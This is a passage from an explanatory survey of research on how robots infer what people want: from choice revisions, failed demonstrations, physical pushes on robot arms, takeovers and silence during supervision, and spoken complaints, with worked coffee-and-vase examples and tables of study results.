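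| Response to the conflict | Rule of rational choice (468 conflicts) | Opposite rule (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. But the rate varied from 79% for one rule to 29% for another. The rule with the lowest rate was the one that most people had endorsed. It requires choosing one lottery over another if, for any given amount, it offers a better chance of winning more than that amount. The researchers could not tell whether people disagreed with what this rule implied or did not understand it.

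Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that people revised their choices clearly more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants who had endorsed and broken this rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original experiment, the same measure gave 71% and 17%. The difference still appeared in the larger study, but most people left their choices unchanged.

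An unrevised choice is hard to interpret, because the person may be tired or may stand by it. Fatigue could explain why, in a version of the original experiment that charged people $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that people break such rules on purpose and consider it rational.

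Some people may also revise their choices out of deference to the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online study of 500 people that included a test of careful thinking. When their lottery choices conflicted with one of the more complicated rules, people with below-average test scores changed their choices 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. People with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

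Even so, deliberate revision avoids several of the problems with regret. Participants revised their choices before anyone rolled the dice that decided their winnings, so outcome bias and hindsight bias could not affect the revisions. They could see the options and the reason for the conflict side by side, which gave them more information than they had when they first chose. The researchers also used the opposite rules to estimate how often people would go along with any rule, a check that a robot lacks when it hears someone voice a regret.

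However, revising a choice only shows which option a person prefers, and she does it without having experienced the outcome. She may not know how much she minds losing the vase until it breaks. After a breakage, the robot could therefore ask her how bad the loss was and whether she would make the same choice again, given a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase. If she still puts the loss at 50 points, the short way was a good choice despite the breakage. If she now puts it at 100, she loses an average of 10 points by the short way and only 8 by the long way, so the robot should change its route.

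## Robots that learn from failed attempts and physical corrections

A robot can learn what a person wants from her failed attempts at a task and from her pushes on its arm while it works. Both signals can arrive earlier than regret, which usually comes after the harm is done. Researchers have tested both on real robots, though mostly with small groups of people and simple tasks such as carrying a cup.

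### Learning from people's failed attempts

Researchers who teach robots by demonstration usually discard failed attempts. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) instead treated them as examples of what not to do. Their *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012) adds that successful demonstrations can be hard to obtain. To teach a robot to ride a unicycle, for example, researchers have to pay an expert or learn to ride one themselves.

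They suggest that a robot can use a person's failed attempt in three ways. It can avoid the movement that failed. It can also search for a successful movement close by, since the attempt shows roughly what the person thought would work. And if she tries several times, the robot can use the differences between her attempts to judge how widely to search.

Their robot learns how fast to move its joints at each position. If the demonstrations had succeeded, it would use the average speed that people chose there, which is the peak of a bell curve. For failed demonstrations, the researchers replace the bell curve with a "donut":

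D(x) = 2 × W(x) − N(x)

Here W is a wide bell curve and N is a narrow one with the same centre. Subtracting N lowers the middle of the curve, so the most likely speeds are on either side of the average. The robot tries speeds well away from the average where people's attempts varied a lot, but copies the attempts where they agreed, because the dip disappears there. If the robot also fails, it adds its own attempt to the data and tries again.

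Grollman and Billard began with tasks that needed only one moving joint, such as making a foam block at the edge of a table stand on end. The robot started from two failed human attempts at each task. These gave it enough information to discover movements that worked, but Grollman and Billard expect that a robot with more joints will need further help from the person. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard used a similar method to teach a robot ping-pong. The robot learned faster from failed human attempts than from a random strategy, especially when the movement could vary in more ways. This is compatible with Grollman and Billard's expectation, since random guesses also become less useful as the number of possible movements grows.

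The method assumes that people nearly succeeded and that their mistakes varied. If a person clips the vase in the same way every time, the robot will copy the mistake because her attempts don't differ there. The method also does not produce a reward function, because it searches for a movement that works and does not learn why the failures were bad.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) describes a program that looks for a reward function that makes its behaviour resemble successful examples and differ from failed ones, as measured by their features. The program learned faster and generalised better than a standard method that used only successes, especially when there were few successful examples.

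But a failed attempt usually differs from a successful one in several ways. In the coffee example, suppose a person succeeds with path A, which is three metres long and avoids every fragile object, and fails with path C, which is one metre long and passes over three of them. A robot that learns to avoid what she did in the failed attempt might infer that she dislikes passing over fragile objects, short paths, or both. If she also counted a short path across a bare table as a success, that would help to rule out a dislike of short paths. Without such an example, the robot has to assume which features made the attempt a failure. People fail while pursuing things they want, so much of a failed attempt may be right.

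### From a push to a reward function

A push raises the same question of which features matter, but the robot at least knows what the person was reacting to. Losey and colleagues developed a way for a robot to learn from a push while it is still carrying out the task. It has four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path according to its current weights.
2. The person pushes the arm. The robot calculates how the push would bend the rest of the path, keeping the start and end fixed and moving neighbouring points smoothly.
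3. The robot adds up the features of the planned path and subtracts them from those of the bent path.
4. It shifts its weights in proportion to this difference, then plans a new path.

As a formula, the third and fourth steps are:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of bent path − features of planned path)

Suppose the robot estimates that the person assigns a penalty of 0.2 to each fragile object and 0.5 to each metre. Path A has a total penalty of 1.5, path B 1.2 and path C 1.1, so the robot sets out along C. The person pushes it onto path B. The robot then updates its weights with a step size of 0.4, subtracting the change instead of adding it because the weights are penalties.

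| | Fragile objects | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path (C) | 3 | 1 |
| Bent path (B) | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | −2 | +1 |
| Cost before the push | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Change in cost | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Cost after the push | 1.0 | 0.1 |

With the new weights, path A scores 0.3, path B 1.2 and path C 3.1, where lower is better. The robot therefore switches to A, although the person only pushed it as far as B. In a simulation with a laptop in the way, a robot that learned like this needed four corrections before it followed the preferred path by itself. A robot that only bent its path needed more.

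The update compares only the planned path with the path bent by the person's push, so the robot does not need to know the person's choice set. But a harder push bends the path further and usually changes the weights more, so a strong or clumsy person might seem to care more than she does.

### A robot that learns and a robot that yields

Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm with seven joints carried a cup, but it began with the wrong weights. In one task it let the cup tilt, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Participants did each task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that gave way while they pushed, then returned to its original path.

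Participants pushed the learning robot for less time and with less force than the other robot, and it followed the path they were asked to teach more closely. They also rated both robots in a survey.

| Average rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Robot that yields | Robot that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.1 |
| Worked with the person | 1.8 | 4.8 |
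| Was predictable | 4.9 | 4.7 |

Learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

The researchers chose what participants should want and showed them the desired path before each task. They also gave the robot the relevant feature, so it had only one weight to learn. The study is good evidence that people can communicate a goal by pushing the robot, but it offers less evidence about how well pushes would reveal preferences people already had, or ones they had not fully worked out.

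### When a push changes too much

In the worked example, the push also reduced the robot's estimate of the cost of a metre from 0.5 to 0.1. The person's true costs are 1 for an object and 0.5 for a metre, so she would go up to two metres out of her way to avoid an object, but the robot would now go up to ten. She accepted a longer path to avoid the objects, and the robot treated this as evidence that she hardly minded distance.

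Losey and colleagues address this by having the robot update only one feature per push, the one that changed most when all features are put on a common scale. If one object and one metre count as equal changes, the robot would raise the penalty per object to 1 and leave the penalty per metre at 0.5. These match the person's true values, but only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

A second study with 12 people compared the two rules. In one task, participants only had to teach the robot to carry the cup lower. In the other, they also had to correct its angle. When both features were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. For example, if a push meant to lower the cup changes its angle more than its height, the robot updates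 only the angle and learns nothing about height from that push.

In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But participants did not push significantly less, and the paths the robot took were about equally good overall. The benefit was mainly in what the robot had learned by the end, which would matter more if it had to do the task again.

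### Corrections that make sense only as a series

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse to improve another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. When she pushes the first arm away from the wet area, it moves closer to the second and squeezes the bag. She then pushes the second arm to restore the bag's shape.

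A robot that treats each push separately will conclude from the first one that she doesn't mind squeezing the bag. It could wait and learn from the final path instead, but then it couldn't improve during the task. The final path may also be misleading, because some parts of it avoid the obstacles while others keep the bag in shape, and no part does both.

Li and colleagues have the robot judge the whole series of pushes together. For each reward function it is considering, the robot adds up the rewards of the paths after each push, giving more weight to recent paths, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares this total with the best total the person could have achieved with the same number of pushes. The closer the two totals are, the more plausible the reward function is. This assumes that people avoid bad outcomes along the way as well as at the end. For instance, a person would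 not crush the groceries even if doing so took fewer pushes.

Nine people corrected the two arms five times each. The robot had to work out which of three reward functions the people had been asked to teach.

| How the robot interpreted the pushes | Correct reward function |
|---|---|
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| The whole series | 82% |

Treating the pushes separately was no better than guessing. In a computer task with 15 people, the final path was about as informative as the whole series of pushes when people corrected one robot, but its accuracy fell sharply when they corrected two robots that had to stay a fixed distance apart. The series therefore matters most when a person can't fix everything at once. The task was easier than learning in a home would be, because one of the robot's three candidates was always correct.

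### When the robot cannot represent the problem

A robot can learn only about features it can represent. If it has no measure of whether a cup is upright, it may interpret a push that straightens the cup as a correction to the cup's height. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) try to make robots detect when none of their explanations fit the person's input.

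They use β, which in the general choice formula measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push:

β = k / [2λ(u² − m²)]

Here u is the strength of the push, and m is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constants k and λ depend on the robot and on how much people mind effort. Suppose a person uses 5 units of force to lower the cup. If 4.9 units would have been enough, u² − m² is about 1. If 1 unit would have been enough, u² − m² is 24, so β is about 24 times lower. In the second case, the person was probably trying to do something other than lower the cup.

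The robot then estimates how likely it is that the push concerned a feature it knows. A push that fits the known features changes the weights by the usual amount, while one that fits badly changes them very little. To calibrate the estimate, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes.

Another 12 people tested the method on four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the feature that participants were trying to correct, estimating β significantly reduced the robot's errors compared with a standard method that learned fully from every push. The methods did about equally well in the other two. Participants noticed less unwanted learning but did not feel that the robot understood the task better. The method protects what the robot has already learned by ignoring misleading pushes, but it does not teach the robot to keep the cup upright.

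The method can also fail when a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. In one experiment, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, which the robot could not represent. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence fell when it used all 12 demonstrations, because others had passed close to the laptop. One person's corrections might not vary enough to reveal the error.

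The method also can't tell whether the robot is missing a feature or uses the wrong model of how people behave. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually. By the robot's measure, the best path was to lower it immediately, so a sensible demonstration looked like a poor one.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask when it can't explain her input. A robot that receives only occasional corrections could discard the ones it can't explain. Discarding them seems riskier if the aim is to learn what people disvalue, because a person's push is evidence that something is wrong even if the robot doesn't know what she objects to.

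### Combining demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) have a robot learn a reward function from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, using neural networks instead of a fixed list of features. The robot makes small random changes to each demonstration and trains the networks to score the original above the altered versions. It does the same with each correction, and also trains the networks to score the correction above the part of the path it replaced. When a person prefers one path to another, the robot trains the networks to score the preferred path higher.

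The researchers tested every combination of these signals with 15 simulated people and two cup-carrying tasks. Each robot received six signals, divided equally among the kinds it could use. The robot that learned from all three kinds had significantly lower technical regret than robots that learned from only one or two.

In Mehta and Losey's simulations, corrections alone or with demonstrations worked better than demonstrations alone, comparisons alone, or comparisons paired with either demonstrations or corrections. By contrast, in Larian and colleagues' grid world, demonstrations were the most informative signal when there were only a few. Mehta and Losey attribute their result to the simulated people giving all their demonstrations before the robot updated its reward function, whereas each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. Corrections may therefore work better partly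 because the person can see what the robot still gets wrong.

Mehta and Losey also ran a study in which 15 real people taught a robot using the full method and three other learning algorithms, giving six signals for each. The full method had the lowest average technical regret in all three tasks, though its advantage over one of the other algorithms was statistically clear in only one task. Participants thought it learned best, but they did not find it significantly easier to teach or show a clear liking for giving several kinds of feedback. The study did not compare a single kind of feedback with a mixture, so the claim that a mixture is better rests on simulated people.

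Learning without a list of features also has drawbacks. In further simulations, robots given all the relevant features in advance often did as well as the neural networks or better, though the networks usually did better when a feature was missing. One of the rival methods learned from a demonstration followed by ten comparisons. When one of three features was missing, it got worse as 500 simulated people answered more questions, because it interpreted their answers using only the two features it had.

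A robot that learns from several kinds of feedback might also be able to tell when one kind is unreliable. Mehta and Losey describe a person who can't reach across a table, so all her demonstrations stop short of the goal, but she can still compare two paths that reach it. They suggest that a robot might use such differences to identify biased signals, but they have not tested this. Their current method would learn that her demonstration was better than slight variations of it, including any that went further. Grollman and Billard, by contrast, assume that there is probably something better near a failed attempt. A robot that received both good and failed demonstrations would need to know which were which.

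### Changing the scene instead of the path

A person can also correct a robot by changing its surroundings. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also move the arm away from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture. The person could have wanted any of these changes. In their approach, the robot repeats the same movement while the person moves objects around until the movement is acceptable. Since the path stays the same, the movement can only have become acceptable because of where the objects now are.

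In the coffee example, she would leave the robot on its path and slide the vase out of the way. The robot could no longer misread her concern for the vase as a preference about distance. People can also edit the scene to express preferences unrelated to the robot's movement, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop.

The system uses a virtual scene, so a person can show the robot a bad situation without causing damage. Each example starts with a situation she objects to and moves towards one she finds acceptable. The program learns a score that falls as the situation improves. Ngui and colleagues tried two main designs. The first receives ready-made measurements of how each object is placed relative to the robot's hand, while the second works out relations between objects itself.

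In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When only the robot moved in the examples, both designs marked the area around the laptop and cup as bad. When the laptop moved, the first design learned roughly the right rule, but the second marked too large an area as bad. An earlier method, which used only the positions of the robot and the objects, did not learn that the laptop was the problem.

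Another test used a rule that applied only when the robot was carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the robot and kept the scene fixed. They added an equal number of examples with a closed cup, in which every position was equally acceptable. The second design learned almost perfectly that the laptop didn't matter when the cup was closed. The examples of what the person didn't mind helped the robot limit the rule to the cases she cared about.

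An edit that stops as soon as the movement becomes acceptable could reveal more than a ranking. If the person slides the vase 40 centimetres from the path and stops there, she has marked the point where she no longer objects. Ngui and colleagues suggest that such edits could show how much a preference matters compared with the effort of moving, but they have not yet tested this.

They also created all the examples themselves and plan a study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. In a real kitchen, a person might move the vase because that is easier than teaching the robot, even though she would rather leave it where it was. The robot would then correctly identify the vase as the problem but misjudge where she wanted it.

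## When people step in, and when they do not

A robot can learn from a push or a moved vase only if a person decides to act, and most of the time people just watch. Many methods for learning from corrections assume that people intervene only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and that they can tell when it is. If both assumptions held, a robot could treat every intervention as a sign of failure and every uninterrupted run as approved.

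### Treating silence as evidence

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, describe an expert supervising a self-driving car. She might not drive exactly as the car does, but she leaves it alone while its driving is good enough. When it skids towards the edge of the track, she takes over, steers it back and returns control. Their program divides each run into three parts:

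1. The car's driving well before the takeover counts as good enough.
2. Its driving just before the takeover counts as bad.
3. The expert's own driving counts as something to copy.

The program then looks for a cost function that keeps the first part below a threshold and the second part above it. In the third part, the expert's action must cost less than any alternative.

Unlike a comparison, this threshold separates driving the expert accepts from driving she doesn't, so it comes closer to showing what she disvalues, but only if she always steps in at the same point. Spencer and colleagues assume that she does, and they told the expert in their experiment to be as consistent as possible.

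The test used a car one-tenth of normal size, which had to take a right-hand corner without crashing. A program that copied 24 full demonstrations never managed it. A program that copied only the takeovers succeeded after 223 steps of expert driving, but it weaved from side to side because most of its examples showed a car recovering from trouble. The new method needed 311 steps, about a minute of expert driving, and steered almost as smoothly as the expert. It did better because it also learned from the stretches when the expert did not step in, which showed what ordinary good driving looked like.

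In simulation, the researchers also varied how readily the expert stepped in. The car seldom reached the situations it most needed to learn about if she stepped in constantly, and it received too little feedback if she hardly ever did.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) interprets takeovers differently. It observes that people tend to step in when a robot struggles to enter a "bottleneck", a narrow stage it must get through to finish the task. Its program gives these moments extra weight in training. On this view, a takeover shows that a step is difficult, and the robot's behaviour up to that point may have been fine.

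### Whether stepping in is worth the effort

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, try to explain why a person steps in at all. They imagine a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is more likely to step in if she expects the robot to hit the jar, and if the jar is made of glass and not plastic. She has to decide before she sees what the robot does next, so her decision depends on what she expects:

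P(she steps in) = Φ(value of her own action − average value of what she expects from the robot − c)

Here c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ converts the result into a probability: 16% at −1, 50% at 0 and 84% at 1.

In the coffee example, the three paths have penalties of 1.5, 2 and 3.5 for the person. Suppose she would take path A herself, and the effort of stepping in has a penalty of 1.

| Path she expects the robot to take | Gain from taking over, minus effort | Chance that she steps in |
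|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 16% |
| B | −0.5 | 31% |
| C | 1 | 84% |

If she expects path B, she will probably stay silent, although she would prefer A. Her silence shows only that the difference is too small to be worth stepping in. The table also shows how silence can mislead a robot. If the robot is about to take path C but she expects it to take A, she has an 84% chance of saying nothing. A robot that assumes she expected C would treat her silence as good evidence that she doesn't mind it.

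The program learns, at the same time, what the person would do and what she expects the robot to do. In one test, a real robot arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its initial policy could not complete the task, but after four rounds of training, with three supervised attempts in each, it succeeded 80% of the time. Methods that instead copied the interventions, or gave them extra weight, barely improved.

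Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people to supervise the arm. Their model was better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions at predicting when these people would step in. This result is more convincing than their simulations, in which the simulated people used the same model to decide when to step in.

They acknowledge as weaknesses that the model assumes people can accurately predict what the robot will do and that it accounts only for the present moment. A real person might see a mistake coming but wait because she knows she can easily fix it afterwards.

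### Supervising a good robot and a poor one

People's expectations of a robot depend on how well it has done so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these expectations affect when people step in. Sixty participants each watched a robot arm place coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times, and could take hold of the arm and redirect it at any time.

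Half the participants supervised a poor robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials if left alone, and the rest supervised a good robot, which would have succeeded in 75%. When either robot was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour half the time and missed the holes altogether the other half.

The researchers also varied how clearly the robot's movement showed where it was going. *Predictable* movements took a short, efficient path. *Legible* movements exaggerated the direction of the target so that an observer could guess it early. *Illegible* movements first headed towards the wrong holes. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

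The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more for successful trials. In fact, the robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the maximum payment.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the good robot, and so correct it later and miss more of its failures. They expected people to distrust the poor robot and correct it when it didn't need help. They report the opposite of each prediction.

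When movements were predictable, participants stepped in after an average of 13.5 seconds with the good robot and 14.3 seconds with the poor one. By then, the good robot had 14% of its path left, compared with 5% for the poor robot. Legible movements gave a similar result. Clearer movement did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether a correction was needed.

The researchers suggest that people expect a lot of a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. If so, what people accept from a robot depends on how well it has performed before. Everyone had the same task, so a robot that inferred strict standards from early corrections would have mistaken high expectations for a difference in values.

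Wang and colleagues also tested the assumption that people trade effort against precision. Participants who pushed harder were slightly more precise, but the correlations were between 0.01 and 0.18, where 1 is a perfect relationship. A robot could therefore learn little about a correction's precision from how hard somebody pushed.

### What silence is worth

The paper gives three rates that affect how a robot should interpret silence:

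| Published rate | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that would have failed | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The first two rows show the reported reversal, in which people withheld necessary corrections from the poor robot and gave needless ones to the good robot. But the third row is incompatible with the first. The poor robot had 1,440 trials that would have failed and 480 that would have succeeded. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about 160 failures uncorrected. Even if they also left all 480 successes alone, a quarter of the uncorrected trials would have been failures, far more than 4.1%.

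The researchers may have swapped some of the labels. Elsewhere, the paper reports 1,411 corrections of the poor robot and 539 of the good one. These numbers fit much better if the first and third rows are switched and the second row is the share of corrections that were needless. People would then have missed about 4% of the poor robot's failures and 7% of the good robot's, as the researchers originally predicted. They would also have shown no clear difference in how often they corrected each robot when it was going to succeed. The reversal is therefore doubtful, but the finding that people corrected the good robot earlier does not depend on these rates.

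The labels also affect the practical advice. Wang and colleagues recommend being more cautious about silence when the robot is good, which follows from the third row as published. But if the first two rows are right, about 26% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials would have failed, and 1% of the good robot's. If the labels were swapped, the figures are about 11% and 3%. Either way, silence is less reliable with the poor robot, mainly because it fails more often, so people have more failures to miss.

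This is a serious problem for a robot that treats a lack of correction as approval. Between one in nine and one in four of the poorly performing robot's "approved" runs would be failures. A robot is also likely to perform worst early in training, when it has the most to learn. Wang and colleagues point out that a needless correction does less harm than a missed one, because it still shows the robot an acceptable way to do the task. A missed correction can teach the robot that a failure was acceptable.

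Silence would probably be even weaker evidence of approval in a kitchen than in the experiment, where participants had nothing else to do and thought they would earn more by catching mistakes. If the robot carries the coffee close to the vase while the person is reading, it can't tell from her silence whether she minds. It would have to consider whether she was watching, how often it fails and how much effort stopping it would have taken.

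### The moments before and after a correction

A robot can avoid some of these problems by learning only from runs in which the person did step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a correction helped a program predict early on where the person wanted the robot arm to go. Once the program had the position where she let go, timing added little to its estimate of exactly which positions were acceptable.

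In a study of 876 corrections, Wang and Fitzgerald turn both the timing of each correction and the new path into comparisons. The data come from the coloured-shapes experiment, though their study lists 120 participants and the original paper reports 60.

For the period after the person steps in, the program matches her new path with the rest of the robot's planned path at 30 points and assumes that she prefers the new path at each one. For the period before, it assumes that each moment was worse than the one before, as if her dissatisfaction grew until she acted. The researchers also tried assuming that the robot's behaviour improved up to some point and then got worse, but this was less accurate.

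They used the comparisons to train programs that score the robot's behaviour, then tested how well the programs could, first, infer where the person wanted the shape to go and, second, predict how many seconds remained before she would step in. The table shows average errors from the runs the researchers used to choose their final settings. An error of zero on the first test would be a perfect match.

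| Comparisons used for training | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment before the correction with the next | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| New path with planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| New path with planned path, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |

A program that combined the first two kinds of comparison did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training. It was not significantly better on either test than the best program using only one kind, but it beat a program adapted from *MILE* on both.

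The second test was easier than predicting corrections in real use. The program already had the correct goal, and every run in the data ended in a correction. It only had to predict when the person would step in, not whether she would, so the study doesn't show how to interpret a run that nobody interrupts. The researchers also left out corrections made in the last tenth of the robot's path. People tended to correct the poorly performing robot very late, so this probably removed many of its corrections.

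Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot with the scores. It is still unknown whether the scores would improve a robot's behaviour or reduce the number of corrections it needs.

### Learning from clumsy takeovers

Clumsy takeovers are a particular problem for developers of large *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers first train these models on demonstrations, then improve them with records of the models' own attempts and of human takeovers.

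*π\*0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a model trained in this way to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A second program, called a *value function*, estimates how well an attempt is going. The developers use it to label each action as better or worse than expected, then train the model to produce the better actions. The method roughly halved failures and more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the harder tasks.

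*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts this method to a humanoid robot for shops. It labels every human intervention as good, whatever the value function estimates, so that the robot learns how people recover from trouble.

*ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, questions this practice. To take over from a humanoid robot, an operator wearing a virtual reality headset has to match the robot's posture with their own body and hands. Operators cannot feel what the robot touches, and they often take over when the robot is already close to failing. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back at first, and a robot that copies them will learn to do the same.

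*ROVE* therefore divides each intervention into an *adaptation* stage, while the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a *recovery* stage, when the task starts progressing again. The robot loses one point for each step and 500 points for failing. It also loses 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage, so the value function doesn't count the operator's hesitation as part of a good recovery.

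The value function is deliberately optimistic. Suppose half the recoveries from a certain position take 20 steps and the other half take 100. At one point per step, the average is a loss of 60 points, which would make a 50-step recovery look good. If the program weights results above its estimate nine times as heavily as results below it, the estimate becomes a loss of 28 points. A 50-step recovery now looks poor, and the robot will try to do better. The program then marks the top 30% of actions, by either the robot or the operator, as examples to follow.

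The researchers tested the method on two tasks, with three rounds of training.

| Task | Success at the start | Success after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a whiteboard (20 trials) | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| Putting bread into a toaster (30 trials) | 56.7% | 86.7% |

A robot that simply copied the interventions often hesitated and did worse on both tasks than one that had learned only from demonstrations. When the researchers moved the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50%. This supports the idea that the adaptation stage misled the robot, but the difference was only three trials out of 20.

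Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, examine how people's corrections vary rather than dividing takeovers into stages. They found that corrections can be consistent in some respects and vary in others. When people helped a robot plug in a phone charger, for example, their corrections varied about three times as much for one joint of the robot's arm as for another.

Their program starts with the action that a vision-language-action model suggests. It predicts how a person would change this action and how much such changes tend to vary for each joint. The robot then looks for the action most likely to complete the task, subject to a limit on how far it can depart from the predicted correction:

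departure = average of (robot's action − predicted correction)² / spread²

Suppose the spread is 0.1 for one joint and 0.3 for another. Moving 0.3 away from the predicted correction counts as 9 for the first joint and 1 for the second. The robot therefore stays closest to what people do where they agree most.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with RL Token, which also learns by trial and error but uses the corrections without accounting for how consistent they are. Both methods had the same amount of robot practice.

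| Task | Success before practice | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 58.3% | 100.0% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

Another method, which cannot use corrections, averaged 42.1%. On the charger task, plain imitation of the corrections reduced success from 90% to 63.3%. RL Token eventually reached 96.7% on that task but needed about three times as much practice.

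A consistent correction can still be wrong. If an operator always holds the charger at the same awkward angle, the robot will stay close to that angle. Grollman and Billard's robot had the same weakness, because it copied failed attempts wherever they agreed. Zhao and colleagues add that their consistency estimates are less reliable where corrections are few, and they leave the case of several operators to future work.

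Both methods could improve on people's takeovers because engineers had already decided what counted as success, such as a clean whiteboard or a charger in its socket. The takeovers helped the robots learn how to reach that goal. A robot trying to learn whether a person minds coffee passing over her vase has no preset measure of success, so it would need a normative assumption to tell a clumsy takeover from a deliberate one.

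Her consistency could still help in that case. If she steers wide of the vase every time but varies the height of the cup, she probably cares about the vase and not the height. The robot could test this by moving the vase and checking whether her path shifts with it.

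## Explanations of what went wrong

The robot wouldn't need this test if the person told it what she was avoiding. In an explanation, she can name the feature she objected to, which a correction alone doesn't identify, and say where else she would object to it.

### One spill and three complaints

Suppose the robot hurries across a person's desk with a full cup of coffee and spills some on her notes. She grabs its arm and sends the robot back to the kitchen. The robot can infer that she would rather have no coffee than let it carry on, but it can't tell why.

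She might then give any of the three explanations in the table. We can turn each one into a reward function by assuming that she assigns 5 points to a delivered coffee, −1 each to going slowly and taking a detour, and −10 to whatever she complains about.

| Her explanation | Fast, over the notes | Slow, over the notes | Fast, round the notes | No delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You were going too fast." | −5 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
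| "You carried it over my notes." | −5 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| "Don't bring me coffee while I'm working." | −5 | −6 | −6 | 0 |

All three reward functions fit the correction, because each gives the robot's original trip −5 points and making no delivery 0 points. But next time, the best choice would be a slow trip over the notes under one, a fast trip round them under another, and no trip at all under the third. None of the explanations includes the size of the penalty, 10 points, so the robot would have to learn it from her other choices.

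Under the third explanation, the complaint stops applying once she finishes work, and the robot can bring her coffee again. A language model can also apply a comment too widely, a problem that *RLVF* (2024) addresses. Some of its sample comments include their own limits, such as a request for cooking analogies when teaching chemistry. A user who asked for that would probably not want cooking analogies in a history lesson.

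### Praise, instructions and descriptions

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* tested how much a program can learn from the messages people naturally send. In its game, a learner has eight seconds to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Colour determines whether an object adds or subtracts points, and shape determines how many. Only the teacher sees the values, and she sends the learner messages after each round.

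The researchers sorted the messages into three kinds. An *evaluation* judges what the learner did, as in "Good job". An *instruction* says what it should have done, such as going to the top left corner. A *description* names the features that matter, for example by saying that yellow is bad. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers' program estimates how positive a message is and which features it refers to. After praise, the program credits every feature of the objects the learner has just collected, and after an instruction, everything in the corner the teacher mentioned. After a description, it adjusts only the features the teacher named.

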